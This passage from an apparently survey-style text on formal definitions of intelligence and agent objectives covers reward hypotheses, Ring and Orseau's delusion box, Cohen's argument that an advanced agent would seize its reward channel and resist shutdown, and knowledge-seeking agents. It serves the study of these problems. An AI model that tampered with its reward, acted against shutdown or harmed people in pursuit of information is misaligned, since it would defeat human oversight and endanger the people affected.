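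Bennett proves that, within this formalism, maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for maximising intelligence, which he understands as the ability to generalise. Minimising description length isn't necessary. He also reports experiments in which choosing weak rules substantially outperformed choosing short ones. He measured length using the closest equivalent of compression that his model allows without bringing back the interpreter, so the experiments support his choice of rule within that model but are weaker evidence against compression in general.

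The subjectivity also probably remains. The number of tasks a rule covers depends on which declarative programs the world is made of, and a finer description of the same machine could change the counts. Counting also gives every task equal weight, which is a choice, just as Legg and Hutter chose to give simple environments more weight. Bennett concedes that the computation is very demanding and suggests making it tractable by restricting it to a domain, such as all the tasks a human would undertake.

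The learner also has to be given a task, and examples alone don't settle which task is meant. Bennett treats "play chess" and "play chess and win" as different tasks, because won games are only a subset of legal games. A learner shown only won games can't tell from them which of the two is intended. Bennett says that people resolve such ambiguities using context.

### Outputs per bit and bits per joule

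Two proposals from 2026 measure intelligence directly as a ratio of results to resources. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence density as

log2 N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly.

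A single logic gate has two outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is 0.25. A table of all products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, which gives a density of about 0.01. Larger tables have even lower densities. A circuit for adding two numbers needs about twice as many gates to handle twice as many digits, so its density stays roughly constant. A program that can add numbers of any length has a fixed description and an unlimited number of outputs, so its density grows without limit. Choi says that only this last kind of system knows addition.

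Choi's measure gives almost the opposite result to Chollet's. A calculator built with such a program knows addition in Choi's sense, but it gets no credit under Chollet's measure because it learned nothing. Choi's measure distinguishes general methods from memorised answers, but it doesn't show how the system acquired its method.

Variety alone isn't enough either, because a very short program that repeats whatever anyone types can produce endless independent outputs, which by the ratio alone would give it an enormous density. To exclude it, one has to specify a domain and its correct outputs. Choi accepts that both N and C depend on the domain and the level of description, and considers this appropriate because intelligence always concerns some set of inputs and outputs.

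Takahashi and Hayashi count energy instead, and propose two measures. The first is the number of new bits about the environment that an agent stores for each joule it uses. If a maze has 1,024 equally likely layouts, a robot that learns the layout gains 10 bits, and if it uses 5 joules to do so, it scores 2 bits per joule. The second measure is empowerment per joule, where empowerment is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. An agent that learns a lot about a place where it can't change anything can score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

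Physics limits the first measure for machines that reuse their memory. Landauer's principle gives the minimum heat released when a machine erases a bit, and it implies that such an agent at room temperature can acquire at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat. Current hardware is far below this limit. Takahashi and Hayashi expect the measures to be useful mainly for comparing systems on the same benchmark.

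The comparison is only fair if everyone counts energy in the same way. A machine that receives blank memory from outside can, in principle, copy information into it while releasing almost no heat. Its bits per joule would then have no upper limit, unless the total included the energy used to prepare the memory. Whoever designs the benchmark must also decide which facts about the environment count. If these included which of 1,024 equally likely wallpaper patterns the maze had, a robot that learned the pattern without using extra energy could double its score, even if its job was only to find the exit.

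## Rewards and utilities supplied from outside

Every benchmark relies on somebody to decide which results count. An agent similarly needs a goal, because knowing the consequences of every action doesn't make any action worth choosing. AIXI gets its goal from a reward signal in its input.

### What program lengths leave open

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, build universal agents from three main parts: a prior ρ over environments, a utility function u on histories, and a horizon function w that determines how much each future cycle counts. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected sum of w × u under ρ. AIXI is the case in which ρ is the universal prior and u is the latest reward.

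Algorithmic information theory determines AIXI's predictions, but not its goal. A designer could replace every reward r in its utility function with 1 – r and leave ρ unchanged. The new agent would make the same predictions about every action, but would choose actions that collect as little reward as possible.

### The reward hypothesis

If rewards are the only way to give an agent a goal, it matters whether they can express every goal. In 2004, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

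They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries that give each history some probability. Their first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
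- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it matches the expected values of some utility function on histories. One could then define the reward for each step as the utility that step adds. But that reward might depend on the whole history so far, so whoever calculated it would need to remember all of it.

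Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom. Putting the same step t at the start of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that

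u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Some simple goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose that an agent presses a button in each of two rounds, and the goal is to press two different buttons. The second press must earn a higher reward for right than for left if the first press was left, and a higher reward for left if the first press was right. No reward that depends only on the latest press can meet both requirements. If the agent's observations include its previous press, the reward can depend on whether the two presses differ, which solves the problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms that detect such tasks and construct a reward for the others.

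Goals with a budget can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10. Plan B earns 8 but uses 12, which is over the budget, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss replaces the chosen plan half of the time with plan C, which earns 3 and uses 6. The mixture of A and C earns 4 on average and uses 8, while the mixture of B and C earns 5.5 and uses 9. Both mixtures are within the budget, so the company now prefers the one with B.

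Bowling and colleagues hold that whether the hypothesis is true depends on which rankings count as goals. They accept that people's behaviour often violates the axioms, but reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it. This is a fair answer to evidence that people make mistakes. It is less convincing for the taxi company, which has an ordinary goal and could state it clearly. Even where the theorem applies, it only turns a ranking into a reward, so somebody must supply the ranking first.

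### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward, and that reward is therefore enough to produce behaviour that shows knowledge, learning, perception and other abilities. For instance, an agent rewarded for finding food in a forest would benefit from seeing well, remembering places and predicting what other animals will do.

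AIXI's Legg–Hutter score doesn't support this claim. AIXI only maximises reward, and the score measures reward, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The vagueness is a problem because, if a correct prediction counts as a reward, a system that learns only to predict also fits the claim, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

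On a narrower reading, the claim is about learning by trial and error from a reward signal. Developers of language models use pretraining as well as reward, but this doesn't show that reward alone couldn't have worked.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to using a single number as the reward in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. Bowling and colleagues report that Markov rewards with several components can express more goals than those with one. But any goal that needs several components violates at least one of the five axioms, so the dispute is partly about whether goals have to satisfy them.

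### The delusion box

Even a reward that expresses the right goal has to reach the agent somehow. Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent and can rewrite the agent's observations. At first it passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. They consider four agents with the same prior but different utility and horizon functions.

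| Agent | What it tries to achieve | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High rewards | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success, as early as possible | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces an easy sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids constant use |

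The reward-seeking agent needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 – P), even if a world without the box would always give the maximum reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 – r), which is 67 per cent if r is 0.5.

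The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because each cycle of delay halves the value of success. If success takes 20 cycles of real work but only 3 cycles of false observations, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^–17, or about 1 in 131,000.

A prediction-seeking agent could use the box to make its observations easy to predict, as a robot could by pointing its camera at a blank wall. If the whole world takes 1,000 bits to specify and the existence of a box takes only 50, the agent will believe in the box after about 50 errors, long before it can predict the world. It can then avoid further errors by programming the box to produce a sequence it already knows.

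The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, because they are equally consistent with every world that contains a box that lets it write them. It has to look at the real environment to find out which of these worlds it is in. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They describe their claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems.

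The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and keep the rest of its observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. This difference matters once the environment can change an agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible change turns the reward-seeking agent into a program that never receives any reward. While its code is intact, the agent can give itself a reward of 1 in every cycle, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for threats means accepting observations that it might fail to predict.

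Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument suggests that this agent would do what its utility function describes. But the function doesn't include anyone's welfare, so the agent would have no reason to avoid a harmful but informative experiment.

### Intervening in the provision of reward

Before the delusion box was proposed, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to take control of its rewards, according to Dixon-Luinenburg (2020). Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne explained how an advanced agent might discover for itself that it could intervene in its rewards.

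Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a computer reads the number from the camera's picture and gives it to the agent as its reward. All the agent's past rewards fit both the hypothesis that the reward equals the number on the display and the hypothesis that it equals the number in the camera's picture.

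The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will reject the first hypothesis. From then on, the best way to earn reward is to control what the camera sees and prevent interference.

The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen describes cases in which several of them fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
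|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that don't require working out a goal along the way |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed to plan differently, including one of Cohen's own |
| It doesn't start out nearly certain that its reward comes from the intended source | A chess program, for which "I get reward by winning" is much the simplest hypothesis |
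| Experiments are cheap | Agents that care only about their next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents with very few possible actions |
| It will beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Agents no more capable than the people trying to stop them |

Cohen expects such an agent to aim for complete control, because people would shut it down if they noticed anything less. Even after succeeding, it would use more energy if that could reduce the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, leaving less for people to grow food. In an article on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

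The interviewers ask whether people could teach the agent that numbers on paper don't count. They could cover the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that the agent could then believe that reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated but still fits the data. He thinks adding enough complications might make the agent ignore the hypothesis, and would like researchers to study this.

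Alex Turner makes another criticism in his post *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that developers use rewards to select or adjust a system during training, and that the system need not want them. The interviewers compare this to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps choosing the dog that does best at a task, later dogs may be good at it without learning that anyone was selecting them.

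Cohen agrees that a program trained only on chess may have winning at chess as its only goal. But an agent that has to play many unfamiliar games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it might be able to tamper with that observation. He also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person unless it was trying to earn reward.

This reply works well for agents that have to discover their goal while they work, but less well for a system that receives no rewards after training. Such a system may have learned useful habits without ever having to model where its rewards came from. An argument about ideal agents can't settle which description fits a particular trained model.

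### Utilities based on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to avoid these problems by defining utility on the world as the agent understands it, instead of on its observations. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history, then calculates utility from the model's internal states. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), gives a formula that averages over the possible histories z of those states:

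u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z).

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees. It could heat the room or hold a lamp to the thermometer. If utility depends on the reading, both work equally well. An agent with a model-based utility function knows that the lamp warms the thermometer and not the room. If it believes the room has only a 5 per cent chance of being at 20 degrees, using the lamp gives it a utility of 0.05 whatever the thermometer shows. It would avoid the delusion box for the same reason. Hibbard also argues that, under some standard assumptions, an agent able to change its own utility function would choose not to.

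The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must describe what to look for in the model. In this example, it has to pick out the part that represents the room. Hibbard acknowledges that such descriptions contain assumptions about the environment, so the method won't work in every environment. This is a serious limitation for a universal agent, whose models can be any programs. A short program that predicts the thermometer well might have no separate part that represents the room. Cohen has a similar concern about giving an agent a written instruction to make the world better. He thinks it may be possible to turn such an instruction into a program that follows it as intended, but hasn't seen a convincing proposal.

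The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than by tampering with their rewards. He gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. His argument holds for models that are wrong about physical dangers, but a model could be good enough to keep an agent safe and still misrepresent what its designer cares about.

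### AIXI with other utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a large class of utility functions, which includes Hibbard's proposals and the later versions of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents. The agent keeps AIXI's prior and maximises the expected value of whatever function its designer supplies, with or without rewards. They do this partly because a reward-maximising agent might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose, so safety researchers may want a utility function that users can specify.

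The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to its value. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle t is worth 1 – 1/t. Pressing one cycle later is always worth more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Unbounded utility functions cause another problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) shows that, under certain assumptions, they leave the expected utility of every policy undefined. This can happen because a short program can specify an enormous number. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^–100 that predicts a utility of 2^200 adds 2^100 to the expected-utility sum, and slightly longer programs can specify far larger utilities.

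### The perilous environment

Some of a universal agent's hypotheses leave part of the probability unassigned, and whether the agent interprets this as death or as ignorance can change what it should do. For example, in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses between two actions in every cycle. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half of the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2^–t.

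An agent that always plays safe gets ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which adds up to 1. An agent that always takes the risk has a 2^–t chance of receiving the reward in cycle t, so its expected total is

2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

This calculation treats the missing probability as the agent's death, after which it earns nothing, so the safe policy is better.

If the missing probability reflects ignorance instead, the world may continue. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule for this case, which assumes the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. Every reward here is either 1 or 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in each remaining cycle. The risky agent then expects at least 1 + 2^–t in cycle t, because it is sure of 1 and has a 2^–t chance of one more. After discounting, the total is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the risky policy is better.

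The table also includes a case where 0 is a possible reward and another where the agent rescales its probabilities as Solomonoff does, which removes the chance that the sequence ends.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with possible rewards of 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, with possible rewards of 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
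| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

When 0 is on the list of possible rewards, the worst continuation gives no reward, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations always agree when rewards are never negative and can be 0. In this example, adding 0 to the list changes the agent's decision even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

The zero point of the reward scale also matters under the death interpretation. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, they become –2 and –1. The safe policy is then worth –2 and the risky one –1/3, so the agent should take the risk, because death ends its losses. Without a chance of death, the subtraction would lower the value of both policies equally and leave their order unchanged. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had already found that agents whose rewards are all negative can become suicidal.

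The pessimistic rule has a technical advantage, since for some utility functions a program can approximate the values from below under this rule but not under the death interpretation. But that isn't evidence about what will happen when a hypothesis stops making predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. A general utility function has no sum of rewards to provide a default, so a designer who chooses the death interpretation has to state how good or bad it is for each possible history to end.

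## Objectives that reward learning

A designer can reward an agent for learning about whatever world it is in, instead of describing a desirable world. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not on hidden properties of the environment. Such a reward can be used in any environment without anyone deciding in advance what counts as success there.

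### Surprise, information gain and compression progress

The simplest such reward is surprise, the agent's log loss on its latest observation. An agent rewarded for surprise tries to raise this loss by going where its forecasts fail, whereas a forecaster tries to keep it low.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If w(ν) is the weight of hypothesis ν before the observation and w′(ν) is its weight afterwards, the gain is

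Σ w′(ν) log2 (w′(ν)/w(ν)),

which is the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Belikov credits with the first formal computational methods for artificial curiosity, proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress. The agent stores its whole history and keeps trying to compress it better. Whenever its compressor improves, the reward is the number of bits the improvement saves on that history.

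Suppose an agent can watch any of three channels, each showing one bit at a time. The first always shows 0, the second shows the tosses of a fair coin, and the third repeats a block of four bits forever. The agent knows all this, but not which of the 16 possible blocks the third channel repeats, and it considers them equally likely.

| Reward | Constant | Fair coin | One of 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
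| Surprise | 0 | 1 bit per toss, forever | 4 bits in total |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 4 bits in total |
| Compression progress | 0 | 0 | Depends on the compressor |

On the third channel, each of the first four bits rules out half of the remaining blocks and gives 1 bit of information gain. After that, the agent knows the block and gains nothing. Each coin toss is as surprising as each of those four bits, but it leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. Over 1,000 symbols, an agent rewarded for surprise would receive 1,000 bits of reward from the coin and only 4 from the block, so it has no reason ever to look at the one channel it could learn from.

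Compression progress depends on how the agent learns. If the compressor stores the first 100 bits of the third channel unchanged, then detects the repetition and keeps only the block, it saves 96 bits. If it detects the repetition after 1,000 bits, it saves 996. A slower compressor therefore gets more reward for the same discovery. An agent that controls its own compressor could gain by delaying the search for a pattern, unless later rewards count for less. A perfect compressor that allowed for all 16 blocks from the start would never improve, so it would get no reward. Compression progress can also reward an agent for finding a pattern in old data without collecting more. An ideal Bayesian agent gains no information that way, because it has already drawn every conclusion that its data support.

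Expected information gain equals expected surprise minus the surprise that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) uses this relationship to design a reward. For the coin, the expected information gain is 1 – 1 = 0, and for each of the first four bits of the block it is 1 – 0 = 1. Many cases lie in between. Suppose that a button lights a lamp either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and the agent considers these equally likely. The first press has an expected surprise of 1 bit, of which 0.47 would remain even if the agent knew the true rate, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

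If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, every toss is expected to give some information about the bias, but the amount soon becomes small. The expected information gain is 0.28 bits for the first toss and about 0.007 bits for the 101st.

### Universal knowledge-seeking agents

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau combines a reward for learning with AIXI's universal prior. He presents the result as a new model of intelligence, halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. He calls the agent completely autonomous because it needs no teacher to give it rewards.

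Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe two versions. The earlier, entropy-seeking agent chooses the actions with the highest expected value of

–log2 ξ(future percepts | history and actions),

where ξ is AIXI's blended environment and the percepts run up to a fixed horizon. This is the agent's total expected surprise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that it is the same as information gain if every environment on the list is deterministic. In that case, ξ's probability for a percept is just the share of the weight that belongs to environments predicting it. A percept with a probability of 1/8 therefore eliminates seven eighths of the weight, and both the surprise and the information gain are 3 bits.

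Entropy and information gain differ when some environments are random. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that the original agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Aslanides demonstrated this in *AIXIjs* (2017) by placing a tile that emitted random percepts next to an agent's starting position. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while an agent that sought information gain ignored it.

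Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced this information-seeking agent to deal with the problem. It maximises

Σ w(ν) D(ν‖ξ),

where w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν, and D(ν‖ξ) is the KL divergence between ν's forecasts of the future percepts and the blend's. An action is valuable if the hypotheses disagree about what will follow it. All of them agree that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, so watching the coin has no value.

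Leike and Hutter report that both agents are asymptotically optimal by their own measures in deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value of what they do approaches the best achievable. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. In the earlier example of the dogmatic prior, AIXI never pressed the right button because doing so might end all reward. An information-seeking agent with the same beliefs would press right and then left. It would learn from the two results which of the three environments it was in, for an expected gain of 1.46 bits, whereas it would learn nothing from pressing left alone. It would do this even though it believed it had an even chance of losing all future reward, because its calculation doesn't include reward.

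Orseau and colleagues also show that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent rewarded only for accurate predictions might jump into a trap where every observation was the same. The information-seeking agent avoids such traps when it can foresee them, but only because it would have nothing more to learn there.

Another problem arises when the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to the next percept add up to less than 1. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the missing probability is the chance that the interaction ends before the percept arrives. Action α reveals which of two environments is real, but the interaction ends first nine times in ten. Action β ends the interaction half of the time and otherwise always shows 0. The entropy formula gives α a value of 0.43 and β a value of 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. If the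 probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, as Solomonoff does, α is worth 1 bit and β is worth 0, so the agent chooses α.

No program can run these agents exactly, but Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate nearly optimal versions with guesses that eventually stop changing.

### Experiments with curious agents

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares several intrinsic rewards on a small grid where lava kills the agent and ice makes it slide unpredictably. The agent starts in a corner and has to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid.

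In the first experiment, the agent always knew its position and direction, and learned by counting what followed each action. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often slid off the ice into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent given the sum of the two rewards made more discoveries per death than the one rewarded for information gain alone.

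An agent needs many visits to ice to learn the odds of sliding each way, just as it would need many flips to learn the bias of a coin. The first agent was therefore gaining real knowledge when it died, though that knowledge was of little use.

In the second experiment, an agent called Dreamer had to learn its own description of the grid from images. Mantiuk and colleagues trained it on intrinsic rewards alone, then tested it on new grids with an ordinary task reward. Training on information gain or on novelty, which rewards rarely visited states, worked best for predictable grids, while empowerment worked best for random ones. Combining information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as using either alone. With novelty, the agent could earn rewards without going anywhere new, because its description of the grid kept changing as it learned.

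On a harmless grid with randomly moving walls, the agent rewarded for information gain fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues say this is contrary to what one might expect from theory. But calculating information gain exactly took too much computation for Dreamer, so they instead used the KL divergence between Dreamer's prediction of the next state and its estimate of that state after seeing it. For a fair coin, this divergence is 1 bit on every toss, however well the agent knows the coin. The result is therefore better evidence about surprise than about information gain.

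Furutanpey and Dustdar tested agents on two other grids. In one, the agent can catch butterflies that move at random, and in the other it can find the exit of a maze. They ran each method 15 times. The maze column shows each method's best average over 20 episodes.

| Method | What it rewards | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze exits reached, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | Nothing | 2.29 | 0% |
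| SMIRL | Familiar situations | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement | Places where several models predict different things | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | Prediction error | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | New situations, minus a penalty for randomness | 3.47 | 79% |
| Extrinsic-DQN | The task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME, Furutanpey and Dustdar's own method, is a single reward meant to make an agent seek surprise where it can still learn and avoid it where it can't. PRIME did reasonably well on both grids, but so did RND, which rewards only prediction error. They suggest this is because the randomness on these grids is fairly uniform, so prediction error tracks information gain. The grids are therefore a weak test of the difference between the two rewards.

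PRIME's estimate of information gain also amounted in practice to counting visits, because its more sophisticated estimate was close to zero. It kept separate counts for each number of butterflies left, so catching one made it treat familiar places as new. Much of its tendency to pursue butterflies therefore came from how its designers chose to count situations.

### Learning as a final goal

Every agent trained on an intrinsic reward later lost its ability to reach the maze's exit. PRIME's success rate fell to 4 per cent by the end of training, while the agent trained on the task itself still reached the exit every time in 14 of its 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar say their theory predicts this, since exploring a maze that an agent already understands earns no further reward.

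The same thing happens to a universal knowledge-seeker. In a deterministic world whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits, it can gain at most about 1,000 bits, for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictor can lose at most that many. Once it has learned everything it can, all actions are equally good. Our world has far more to learn than any agent is likely to exhaust, but an agent would still lose interest in each subject as it mastered it. An agent whose only goal was information gain would have no reason to keep running a power station it fully understood.

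Information gain also doesn't depend on what the knowledge is for. Finding out which of 16 drugs cures a disease provides 4 bits, and so does finding out which of 16 patterns a stranger has drawn in the sand. If the drawing is nearer, the agent will look at that first. If the fastest way to test the drugs is to give them to people without their consent, the agent will do so, because the harm isn't part of its objective. It also has no reason to preserve a book or an animal once it has learned all it can from it.

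In the MIRI interview, Orseau defends knowledge-seeking on different grounds. He says an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, which is why Ring and Orseau expected their knowledge-seeking agent not to deceive itself with the delusion box. He thinks knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

### Exploration in dangerous environments

Exploration can also endanger the agent, even when the purpose is to find reward. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every computable environment. They proved that in a dangerous environment, such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

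They call an agent "incapacitated" when it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, this would mean losing most of its ability to act. They compare this to a mental hospital's concern about pens, since anyone who can use a pen can also hurt themselves with it.

The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to almost perfect rewards forever. The proof then shows that the agent must keep trying every plan that a program can carry out, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose that an agent jumps from a low wall ten times, gets no reward, and decides never to jump again. A program can describe an environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh jump. In that environment the agent would fall short of the optimum forever, which would break the guarantee.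 The same argument applies after any number of jumps and to any other plan that a program can carry out.

Some of those plans may be fatal. If a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 1 per cent, and it falls towards zero with further attempts. The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to try such plans. A similar theorem applies to agents with the weaker guarantee that their average shortfall goes to zero, as long as the opportunities arise in a steady share of cycles.

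The theorem doesn't specify how soon any of this will happen. It also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, including those in which the eleventh jump leads to paradise. AIXI isn't guaranteed to succeed in all of them and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable.

They illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of one half that it never gives a reward. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, a further attempt has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent should give up. It may miss a better reward, but it avoids losing the certain 0.5 by trying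 forever.

The theorem applies to agents that seek reward, including BayesExp and the later agent Inq, which both explore by following a knowledge-seeking policy in order to find more reward. It doesn't cover an agent whose only goal is knowledge.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a safer agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to gain more information from doing so. When it acts itself, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. Because its prior contains finite uncertainty, it has a finite amount to learn. They prove that the chance of calling on the mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

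The test of Mentee used a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that deducts 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee called on the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps and scored higher than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, averaged over 20 runs. Mentee can still act dangerously when it follows its own beliefs, and the method relies on the mentor's judgement about which experiments are safe.

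### Learning as a means

Many researchers who propose rewarding learning don't intend it to be an agent's only goal. Orseau comes closest to making it the only one. He says that for a knowledge-seeking agent "exploration is exploitation", so it never has to choose between learning and pursuing its goal. Schmidhuber's formulation lets a designer combine compression progress with an external reward. Belikov is interested in what agents can develop without a shared external objective, but argues that more capable systems may need several complementary objectives, along with memory, communication and limits on resources.

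For others, learning serves a task that somebody else has chosen. Leike and Hutter describe knowledge-seeking as something one can add to AIXI because AIXI doesn't explore enough. BayesExp, for example, seeks information when it expects to gain more than a threshold, which falls over time, and otherwise seeks reward. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest using their reward as a bonus alongside a task reward, or for training before the task begins. They would save a copy of the agent at its peak in the maze, before its interest fades.

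This reply deals well with the objection that the reward for learning runs out. A bonus that disappears once an agent understands its surroundings is useful, because it leaves the agent free to work on its task. The reply answers the objection about harm less completely. Suppose a designer values each bit of information at 0.1 units of reward, and the task reward counts an injury to a bystander as –1. The agent won't injure someone to gain 4 bits, but it will to gain 11. If the task reward doesn't penalise injuries to bystanders, even a fraction of a bit will be enough.

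## Objectives that reward control or low surprise

An agent rewarded only for learning gets no more reward from a place once it fully understands it. A designer can instead reward an agent for being able to influence what happens next, or for keeping its observations close to what its model of the world expects. Both objectives still give the agent reasons to act when it has nothing left to learn. For example, a robot that fully understands a door can still use it to choose between two rooms, and an animal has to keep eating however well it knows where the food is.

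### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, in which an agent's actions are the messages and its later observations are what arrives. The empowerment of a situation is the capacity of this channel,

E = max over p(a) of I(A; O).

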